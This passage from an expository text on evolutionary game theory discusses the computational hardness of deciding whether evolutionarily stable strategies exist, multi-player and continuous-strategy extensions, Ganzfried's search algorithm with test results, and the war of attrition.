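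Conitzer then adds a copy of each vertex and of s₀ so that no ESS can use them, which turns the nine-action example into a game with 14 actions. An action with a duplicate cannot be in the support of any ESS, so an ESS can use only settings. The copies give mutants no advantage. Deciding whether a game has an ESS is therefore Σ₂ᴾ-hard, and Etessami and Lochbihler's upper bound makes it Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Ganzfried still cited this as the exact complexity in March 2026.

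SAT solvers, programs that decide satisfiability, are often fast on large formulas and can handle many NP problems after a suitable translation. Blanc and Hansen conclude that there is no simple way to compute an ESS with one. Regular ESSs are easier to handle with these solvers, because deciding whether one exists is an NP problem.

### Removing the duplicates

Merging duplicate actions before looking for an ESS would not make the problem easy. Conitzer acknowledges that using duplicates may look like cheating, but avoids them by replacing each barred action with three versions. These earn the same as the original against all other actions and play rock-paper-scissors among themselves, with a payoff of 1 added for a win and subtracted for a loss. The nine-action example then becomes a game with 19 actions, none of them duplicates.

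No ESS can use any of the three versions. A resident that did would divide some of its probability among them. Rock-paper-scissors has no ESS, so some other division would do at least as well as the resident's. Mutants who used that division and otherwise copied the residents could not be driven out.

Conitzer shows that deciding whether an evolutionarily stable strategy exists remains Σ₂ᴾ-hard even if every action is the only best response to some mixed strategy. No action in such a game is redundant, so deleting redundant actions cannot simplify it.

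### Games in which both players earn the same

Avramopoulos proved that checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is coNP-complete even in doubly symmetric games, where the ESSs are the strict local maxima of the average payoff. For any symmetric game and strategy x, there is a quadratic function that has a strict local maximum at x exactly when x is an ESS, and this function can be rewritten as the average payoff of a doubly symmetric game.

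This result also follows from Nisan's game, because its payoff matrix is already symmetric. The game also implies that deciding existence is coDP-hard in doubly symmetric games. In optimisation more broadly, *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a quadratic function has a strict local minimum over a polyhedron, even if all the numbers involved are small.

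These results are compatible with the fact that almost every doubly symmetric game has an ESS, because the hard cases are exceptions. Nisan's game lacks an ESS only when the largest clique has exactly k vertices, and then action 0 ties with the clique mixture. If the payoff 1 − 1/(2k) were slightly lower everywhere it appears, the clique mixture would be an ESS, and if it were slightly higher, action 0 would be.

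### Ties and perturbed payoffs

The difficulty of checking whether a strategy is an ESS generally depends on exact ties, meaning strategies outside its support that do as well against it as it does against itself. In almost all games every ESS is regular, which means it has no such ties, and the complexity of deciding whether one exists then drops from Σ₂ᴾ to NP. Conitzer's rock-paper-scissors construction removes duplicate strategies but not ties. In the example, two vertices and the versions of s₀ still do as well against the ESS as it does against itself.

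Melissourgos and Spirakis (2017), in *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide*, examined how much the payoffs in Etessami and Lochbihler's clique game can change before the reduction fails. The original payoffs are 0, 1 − 1/k and 1. Melissourgos and Spirakis replaced every 0 with τ and every 1 with ρ and worked out which values preserve the link between ESSs and cliques. For a graph with 10 vertices, ρ can be anywhere between about 0.967 and 1, and the range for τ depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.99, τ can be anything from 0.09 up to 0.18.

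Their main theorem replaces 1 − 1/k with a value closer to 1 and lets all three values vary independently within fixed but much narrower ranges. With 10 vertices, their formulas give a range for ρ less than 0.0003 wide, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n⁴ as the number of vertices n grows.

Melissourgos and Spirakis's theorem does not support their suggestion that the problem stays hard under smoothed analysis, which measures a method's performance after small random changes to the input. The theorem requires all payoffs that start with the same value to change together, so every vertex still ties with action a. If each payoff changed separately, the vertices would almost certainly stop tying with a. Action a would then be either a strict equilibrium or not an equilibrium, and checking it would take one comparison per action.

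The satisfiability game's stable mixtures have no ties and survive small payoff changes. But an assignment that violates a clause fails to be an ESS only because that clause ties with it exactly, so a slight fall in the clause's payoffs could make the assignment an ESS. None of these reductions therefore shows that existence remains hard to decide when every payoff varies separately.

### Does hardness count against the concept?

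Nisan regards the result that even recognising an ESS is hard as "somewhat critical of the whole notion of ESS". Avramopoulos thinks the hardness results cast doubt on evolutionary stability as a general foundation for theories of evolution. Conitzer finds it ironic that an ESS, which many people see as the result of a simple process, is less tractable than a Nash equilibrium, and suggests that modified concepts may be needed. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, and checking a proposed equilibrium is easy. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, surveys what such hardness results imply for behaviour as well as for computation.

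The argument is strongest as a claim about whether populations reach an ESS. A computer can simulate a population that changes according to a simple rule. If the population always reached an ESS quickly when one existed, the simulation would solve satisfiability quickly. So unless P = NP, for any such rule, some games have an ESS but the population does not reach one quickly. This is consistent with the standard theory, which guarantees only that an ESS attracts populations that start nearby.

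The difficulty of checking matters less for evolution, because a population does not have to verify that its strategy is stable. The strategy persists unless a successful mutant appears. In the clique game, a mutant that plays a single vertex earns nothing against its own kind and fails. A successful invasion needs a group that uses the vertices of a large clique in suitable proportions, and such a group may be as hard for mutation to produce as for a computer to find. A strategy that is not an ESS can therefore persist for a long time.

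Asymptotic stability under the replicator dynamics is also hard to check. In doubly symmetric games, a strategy is asymptotically stable exactly when it is an ESS, and Avramopoulos concludes that recognising an asymptotically stable state is coNP-complete too.

Hardness results describe the worst cases, and Conitzer notes that ESSs may still be quick to find in most games that arise in practice. Results on random games support this. Hart and colleagues showed that a large game with independent uniform or normal payoffs almost certainly has an ESS that uses just two actions. With 1,000 actions there are 499,500 pairs, so checking each pair against all the actions takes about 500 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds.

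But this works only if the search finds an ESS. If no small support has one, the search must also rule out the larger supports, and the known limits on support size do not help much. A limit of n^(2/3) actions still allows supports of up to 100 actions in a game with 1,000, and there are more than 10¹³⁹ sets of exactly 100. Real payoffs are also seldom independent, as Duong and Han point out.

Structure is a better reason for optimism, because many games that biologists study have few actions or a special form. With 20 actions, a computer can search all the supports, and in zero-sum games it needs to look only for strict equilibria. Other structure appears when a game's replicator dynamics are rewritten as a model of interacting species, with a growth rate for each species and a number for each effect of one species on another. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (September 2026)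 gives a result that uses only the signs of these numbers. If no ecology with the same signs allows all the species to coexist stably, the game has no ESS that uses every action. Unlike the ties in the hardness proofs, these signs do not change when the payoffs change slightly.

For large games without such structure, the objection still holds. It also applies to games in stages, since an ordinary game is a game with one stage. Accepting only regular ESSs would answer Nisan's criticism, because a computer can recognise a regular ESS in polynomial time, and in almost all games it would exclude no ESS. But finding a regular ESS, or showing that there is none, would still be NP-hard.

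## Games with more players or a continuous range of choices

The results so far concern two players who choose from a finite list of actions, so one payoff matrix describes the game. Many contests have more players or a continuous range of choices. Blanc and Hansen mention a model in which killer whales that hunt together play a Stag Hunt with many players. An animal that waits for a rival to give up can wait any length of time. The definition of an ESS extends to both kinds of game, but several convenient facts about ESSs do not.

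### A further tie-break for each extra player

In a symmetric game with n players, a payoff depends on a player's own action and on how many of the other n − 1 players choose each action. Take a population in which a share ε plays the mutant strategy y and everyone else plays the resident strategy x. Let d_j be the resident's lead over the mutant when exactly j of their n − 1 opponents are mutants. In a two-player game, d₀ and d₁ are the leads r and m. If chance picks the opponents, the resident's overall lead is

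Σ C(n − 1, j) εʲ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ d_j, summed over j from 0 to n − 1,

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j opponents from n − 1.

For small ε, the first non-zero term outweighs all the later ones. So x is an ESS if, for every mutant, at least one d_j is non-zero and the first such d_j is positive. Günter Palm extended the concept to several players in 1984, and Mark Broom, Chris Cannings and Glenn Vickers gave this version in 1997. A game with n players needs at most n − 1 tie-breaks.

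One of Ganzfried's examples shows why the later tie-breaks matter. Three players each earn 2 if they all choose action 1 and 0 otherwise. If the residents always choose action 2, mutants who choose action 1 tie with them when none or one of their two opponents is a mutant. The mutants do better only when both opponents are mutants, so d₂ = −2. They earn 2ε² on average while the residents earn 0, so action 2 is not an ESS.

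Extra players do not change the ESSs if each payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player encounters, because the resident's lead is then n − 1 times its two-player lead. Ganzfried's model of three types of tumour cell, in which each cell interacts with two neighbours, is an example.

### Two equilibria on one support

In another of Ganzfried's games, the payoffs do not add up in this way.

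| Payoff to one player | Both opponents play 1 | One plays 1, one plays 2 | Both opponents play 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Action 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

If a share p of the population plays action 1 and q = 1 − p plays action 2, action 1 earns −3p² − 3q² and action 2 earns p² − 6pq − q². The difference is

−4p² + 6pq − 2q² = −2(2p − q)(p − q).

This difference is zero at p = 1/3 and p = 1/2, so the game has two equilibria that mix the same two actions. In a two-player game the difference would be linear in p, so it could be zero at only one point unless it were zero everywhere.

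Action 2 earns more when p is below 1/3 or above 1/2, and action 1 earns more in between. Near p = 1/2, the rarer action earns more, so the mixture (1/2, 1/2) is an ESS. Near p = 1/3, after any small change in p, the action that has become more common earns more, so (1/3, 2/3) is unstable. Always playing action 2 is a strict equilibrium and so also an ESS.

The support of this pure ESS lies inside the support of the mixed one, which the Bishop-Cannings theorem rules out in two-player games. The proof of that theorem works only if the resident's performance against mutants settles every tie. Here, rare mutants who play action 2 do worse than residents who mix half and half, but the mutants' performance against one another depends on d₂ as well as d₁.

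With three players, unlike with two, residents can be ahead of both a small and a large group of mutants but behind a group of intermediate size. For example, if residents play action 2 and mutants, who make up a share ε of the population, play action 1, the residents' lead is 2(1 − 2ε)(1 − 3ε). This is positive when ε is below 1/3 or above 1/2, and negative in between.

The number of players may itself vary. Kontorovsky, Pinasco and Vazguez (2021), in *Random Multi-Player Games*, study a population whose members fight a two-player duel with probability p and otherwise a three-player "truel". Everyone is either a perfect shot or a mediocre one who hits half the time. A perfect shot beats a mediocre one in three duels out of four. In a truel, however, two perfect shots aim at each other first, so a mediocre player who faces both of them survives half the time and they survive a quarter of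 the time each. From the payoffs in the paper, a perfect shot's advantage when a share s of the population shoots perfectly is

p/4 − (1 − p)(1 + 3s)/24.

This falls as s rises, so whenever it crosses zero, the mixture at that point is an ESS. It crosses zero for p between 1/7 and 2/5, and at p = 1/4 a third of the population shoots perfectly. Kontorovsky and colleagues also consider the case where the advantage of one action touches zero without changing sign. Mutants on one side of the mixture then do better than residents, so the mixture is not an ESS.

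### When no single barrier holds

The proof that one invasion barrier works against every mutant in a two-player game relies on each mutant's barrier varying continuously with the mutant's strategy, which may not hold in games with more players.

Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, gives a four-player example in which action 1 always earns 0 and the order of the opponents does not matter.

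| The three opponents play | Action 2 earns | Action 3 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Any other combination | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the residents always play action 1, and that mutants play action 2 with probability δ and action 3 otherwise. Multiplying out the payoffs gives the residents' lead as

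3ε(2δ² − 4δε + ε²).

For any fixed δ this is positive when ε is small enough, including at δ = 0, where it equals 3ε³. Action 1 is therefore an ESS. But the lead reaches zero at ε = (2 − √2)δ, or about 0.59δ, so the barrier shrinks to zero as δ does. Mutants who always play action 3 cannot invade, but the barrier against mutants who play action 2 once in a hundred times is only 0.59%. If these mutants reach 1% of the population, they keep spreading until they make up about 3.4%.

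The reason is the order of the tie-breaks. The first comparison is always a tie here, residents lead by 2δ² in the second, and mutants lead by 4δ(1 − δ) in the third. The second comparison decides the outcome when mutants are extremely rare, but for small δ the residents' lead in it is far smaller than the mutants' lead in the third. Selection is very weak in either direction, however. With ε and δ both at 1%, the mutants are ahead by three millionths of a payoff unit.

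Such a failure needs at least four players. With three, the barrier could shrink to zero only near a mutant that ties in the first two comparisons, and the definition then requires the residents to win the third by a positive margin. A mutant close to that one may win the second comparison, but only if it sometimes plays an action that is not a best response to the residents. Playing that action lowers its payoff against residents in proportion to how often it does so. Its gain in the second comparison is at most proportional to the same frequency, and has little effect when mutants are rare. The residents therefore stay ahead of all such mutants whenever the mutants' share of the population is below a single threshold.

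Palm showed that an ESS has a common barrier exactly when it is locally superior. With n players, a strategy x is locally superior if, for every nearby strategy y ≠ x, x earns more than y against n − 1 opponents who all play y. Milchtaich's action 1 is not locally superior. If a player's opponents all play actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1 − ε, ε²/2 and ε − ε²/2, the player earns less by always choosing action 1 than by playing the same mix, however small ε is.

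The earlier argument about dynamics relies on local superiority. When each individual plays one action, the quantity P, which is highest at x, still grows at the rate by which x outperforms the population. A locally superior strategy therefore attracts nearby populations whatever the number of players, but the argument does not apply to an ESS without a common barrier.

Milchtaich proposes a condition between the two. It requires x to earn more on average than every nearby y when the number of opponents playing y is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. This amounts to averaging the resident's payoff advantage over all mutant shares from 0 to 1. In two-player games, the condition is equivalent to evolutionary stability. With different payoffs in the table above, action 1 meets this condition but is not locally superior. That example also refutes a published theorem by Vincent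 Crawford stating that every ESS has a common barrier.

Accinelli, Martins and Oviedo (2019) prove in *Evolutionary Game Theory: A Generalization of the ESS Definition* that a symmetric game with three or more players still has only finitely many ESSs.

### Harder to decide

With three players, the equations that fix the probabilities of an ESS are quadratic instead of linear. Suppose that action 1 earns −1 if both opponents also choose it and 1 otherwise, while action 2 always earns 0. If each opponent chooses action 1 with probability p, its expected payoff is 1 − 2p², so the game's only ESS plays action 1 with probability 1/√2, which is irrational. The argument that placed the two-player problem in Σ₂ᴾ relied on writing the ESS probabilities as short fractions, so it no longer applies.

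Blanc and Hansen instead use complexity classes based on formulas about real numbers. These formulas use "and", "or" and "not" to combine polynomial equations and inequalities.

- ∃ℝ contains the problems that ask whether some real numbers make a formula true. It includes all of NP.
- ∀ℝ contains those that ask whether a formula is true for all real numbers. Deciding that a system of polynomial equations has no solution is a complete problem for this class.
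- ∃∀ℝ contains those that ask whether there are real numbers such that a formula is true for all values of its other variables.
- ∃ᴰ·∀ℝ is the version of ∃∀ℝ in which the numbers chosen first must each be 0 or 1. It includes all of Σ₂ᴾ.

Blanc and Hansen prove that checking whether a given strategy is an ESS in a five-player game is complete for ∀ℝ. Deciding whether such a game has an ESS is hard for ∃ᴰ·∀ℝ and belongs to ∃∀ℝ. The same results hold for locally superior strategies. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ is larger than NP, though Blanc and Hansen think it likely.

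Their proof starts from a polynomial F(y, z) that is never negative. Each term multiplies four of the z variables, and the y variables are switches that turn terms on or off. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches keeps F above zero for every list of probabilities z. In the corresponding game, some actions represent a term together with a switch setting, and others represent a z variable. Blanc and Hansen duplicate the variable actions, so no ESS can use them. They arrange the other payoffs so that an ESS must play all the terms equally often with consistent switch settings, which means each candidate ESS corresponds to one setting of y.

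Mutants who choose variables with probabilities z earn the same as the residents when fewer than three of their four opponents are mutants. With three mutant opponents, the four mutants name four variables and the remaining resident names a term. If the variables match the term, the mutants' payoff changes by an amount that depends on the term's coefficient. On average, the mutants earn F(y, z) less than the residents in this case. They can invade if F(y, z) = 0, because they then tie with the residents in every comparison.

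The proof needs five players because it uses four to represent the variables and a fifth to represent the term. It leaves open how much harder the problem is with three or four players than with two. The exact complexity of deciding whether an ESS exists is open even for five players. Every ESS is isolated from the others, so Blanc and Hansen suggest that the upper bound might use a choice among finitely many candidates instead of a choice of real numbers.

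### An algorithm for three players

Ganzfried first posted an algorithm for games with three or more players in November 2025. Like the two-player search, it goes through the possible supports, but it cannot stop after one equilibrium per support, because in the game with equilibria at 1/3 and 1/2 it might find only the unstable one. After finding each equilibrium, it looks for the equilibrium on the same support farthest from those already found, and stops when the farthest is within 0.001 of one of them.

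The algorithm accepts strict equilibria immediately and then checks the remaining candidates against each pure mutant. For a candidate that passes, it searches for the mixed best response with the smallest d₁, the residents' lead when one opponent is a mutant. If that lead is practically zero, it searches for the smallest d₂ among the mutants that tie. These problems contain products of two or three unknown probabilities, so the algorithm adds variables that stand for the products and uses a solver for non-convex quadratic programs.

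Ganzfried tested it on a laptop with 100 random three-player games of each size, drawing the payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Actions | Mean time for a full search (seconds) | Equilibria found | ESSs found | Games with no ESS found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 272 | 168 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 374 | 183 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 640 | 218 | 5 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 833 | 227 | 2 |
| 7 | 6.41 | 1,102 | 244 | 4 |
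| 8 | 15.14 | 1,482 | 258 | 4 |

With eight actions, finding a single ESS took 0.67 seconds on average, but less than a hundredth of a second in the median game. Most ESSs use one or two actions. The average number of pure ESSs per game stayed between 0.91 and 1.09, close to the value of one expected from Haigh's argument.

The counts depend on the tolerances of the algorithm, which treats payoffs within 0.00001 of each other as equal, ignores equilibria that play an action in their support with probability below 0.0001, and does not look for mixed mutants within a distance of 0.01 of the resident. The search must also have missed or merged at least one equilibrium in the games with six actions, because each of the 100 games has an odd number of equilibria, so the total must be even, but the search found 833.

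The stability test can also give wrong results. With random payoffs, exact ties in d₁ have probability zero for a mixed equilibrium that uses all its best responses, so d₁ alone decides whether it is an ESS. But, as in Ganzfried's two-player test, the algorithm treats a lead smaller than the payoff tolerance as a tie and goes on to d₂. It rejected 39 candidates at d₂ across the six sets of games. Most were probably ESSs with a small lead, so some of the 20 games listed without an ESS may have one.

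The method extends to more players without increasing the number of supports, because all players use the same support in a symmetric equilibrium. But the programs grow, since each extra player adds a factor to the products, and in the worst case the number of extra variables rises exponentially with the number of players.

### The war of attrition

In a waiting contest, each player chooses from a continuous range of waiting times instead of a finite list of actions. Two animals compete for a prize worth V, and the one that waits longer wins it. Each animal's payoff falls by 1 per unit of time until the first one leaves. If both leave at the same time, each wins with probability 1/2.

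No fixed waiting time t is an equilibrium. If everyone waits for t, each animal earns V/2 − t, and one that waits slightly longer earns about V − t. A stable population must therefore have a mix of waiting times, and the equilibrium condition determines their distribution.

Let S(t) be the probability that an opponent waits longer than t. Consider an animal that is still waiting at time t and decides whether to stay for a further short time dt. Staying costs dt, and it wins V if the opponent leaves in that interval. All waiting times can earn the same only if the cost equals the expected gain, so the opponent must leave with probability dt/V. S therefore falls at the rate S/V, which gives

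S(t) = e^(−t/V),

and the density of waiting times is (1/V)e^(−t/V). The average waiting time is V. An animal that leaves at once earns 0, so every other waiting time also earns 0 against this mixture.

Every mutant therefore earns the same payoff against the residents as they earn against each other, so the stability condition has to hold against every mutant. Bishop and Cannings proved that it does. The version of the proof below uses the fact that the two players' payoffs in any contest add up to the prize minus twice the shorter waiting time.

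Let G(t) be the probability that a mutant waits longer than t. The average of the shorter of two waiting times is the integral, over all t, of the probability that both animals are still waiting. It is ∫G² for two mutants and ∫SG for a resident and a mutant. Two mutants share the total equally, so

u(y, y) = V/2 − ∫G² dt.

A resident and a mutant together earn V − 2∫SG. The mutant's part is zero, because everyone earns 0 against the resident mixture, so

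u(x, y) = V − 2∫SG dt.

Since ∫S² = V/2, the resident's lead against mutants is

u(x, y) − u(y, y) = ∫(G − S)² dt.

This is positive unless the mutants' waiting times have the same distribution as the residents', so the mixture is an ESS. The result has the same form as the squared difference in the Hawk-Dove game. For example, mutants that always wait for exactly V earn −V/2 against each other, while residents earn about −0.26V against them.

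The same identity holds for every mutant that ties with an equilibrium of this game, even if animals can wait only up to a limit L. If L is below V/2, waiting until the end is a strict equilibrium, since it earns V/2 − L and leaving early earns less. If L is above V/2, the stable mixture follows the same density up to L − V/2, and the remaining animals all wait until L. None leaves in between, because an animal that has waited until L − V/2 would lose another V/2 by staying to the end, for an even chance of winning V.

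### What counts as a small change

When players choose from a finite list of actions, a population changes slightly only if few individuals change what they do. When actions form a continuum, everyone can also change their action slightly. The ESS condition requires the resident strategy to resist a few individuals who may behave very differently, but not a slight shift by the whole population.

Suppose that each player chooses a number, and that choosing a against an opponent who chooses c earns

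−a² + kac,

where k is a positive constant. Against an opponent who chooses 0, any number other than 0 loses a². So 0 is a strict equilibrium, and therefore an ESS, for every k. If k is above 1, its invasion barrier against mutants who choose c is 1/k, whatever c is, and mutants who mix have a barrier at least as high. With k = 3, a population that chooses 0 can withstand any group of mutants smaller than a third of the population.

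Now let the choices in the population follow a normal distribution with a small mean μ and a small variance v. The payoff is quadratic, so the replicator dynamics keep the distribution normal, and

dμ/dt = (k − 2)μv and dv/dt = −2v².

The mean returns to 0 if k is below 2 but moves away if k is above 2, however close to 0 the population started. At k = 3, it grows in proportion to √(1 + 2v₀t), where v₀ is the initial variance. A common invasion barrier does not prevent this, because every individual has moved, so there is no small group of mutants for the residents to outperform.

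A continuum of choices can also remove the common barrier, even with two players. If the payoff is −a⁴ + ac instead, 0 is still a strict equilibrium, but its barrier against mutants who choose a small number c is c², which shrinks to 0 as c does. This was ruled out in a finite game because a strategy close to the resident's must be a mixture that usually plays the resident's actions.

In 1981, Ilan Eshel and Uzi Motro proposed a test for shifts by the whole population. An equilibrium is a continuously stable strategy if, whenever everyone chooses a number close to it, a small deviation raises a player's payoff only if it goes towards the equilibrium. In the first example, the best reply to c is kc/2, which is closer to 0 than c is exactly when k < 2. Milchtaich's *Static Stability in Games* (2007) shows that a similar condition applies with more players, but it depends on the combined influence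 of all the opponents. If each of n − 1 opponents adds kac to the payoff, k has to be below 2/(n − 1).

In *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models*, Jörg Oechssler and Frank Riedel (2002) treated two populations as close, in what mathematicians call the weak topology, if one can turn into the other when most individuals change their strategies only slightly and a few change theirs by any amount. They showed that, with this definition, neither the ESS condition nor continuous stability guarantees that a population stays near an equilibrium under the replicator dynamics.

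They proposed a stricter condition, evolutionary robustness, which is local superiority with the wider meaning of "nearby". The resident must earn more against every nearby population than that population earns against itself. They proved that in doubly symmetric games, populations that start close to a robust equilibrium remain close. In the example, a population whose choices have mean μ and average square m₂ earns kμ² − m₂ against itself, while the resident choice 0 earns nothing against it. Since μ² is at most m₂, 0 is robust for k < 1. For k between 1 and 2 it is not robust, although the normal populations above return to it, so robustness is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

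The appropriate meaning of "small" depends on what disturbs the population. The ESS condition is suitable for rare mutations with large effects, while the stricter test is suitable for slight errors by everyone or a gradual change in conditions that affects all individuals. Milchtaich recommends that the definition of a game include which strategies count as close, because the payoffs alone do not determine this.

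The resident strategy in the war of attrition passes both tests. Its payoff advantage, ∫(G − S)², is positive against every other distribution of waiting times, whether a few animals have changed their behaviour greatly or all have changed it slightly.
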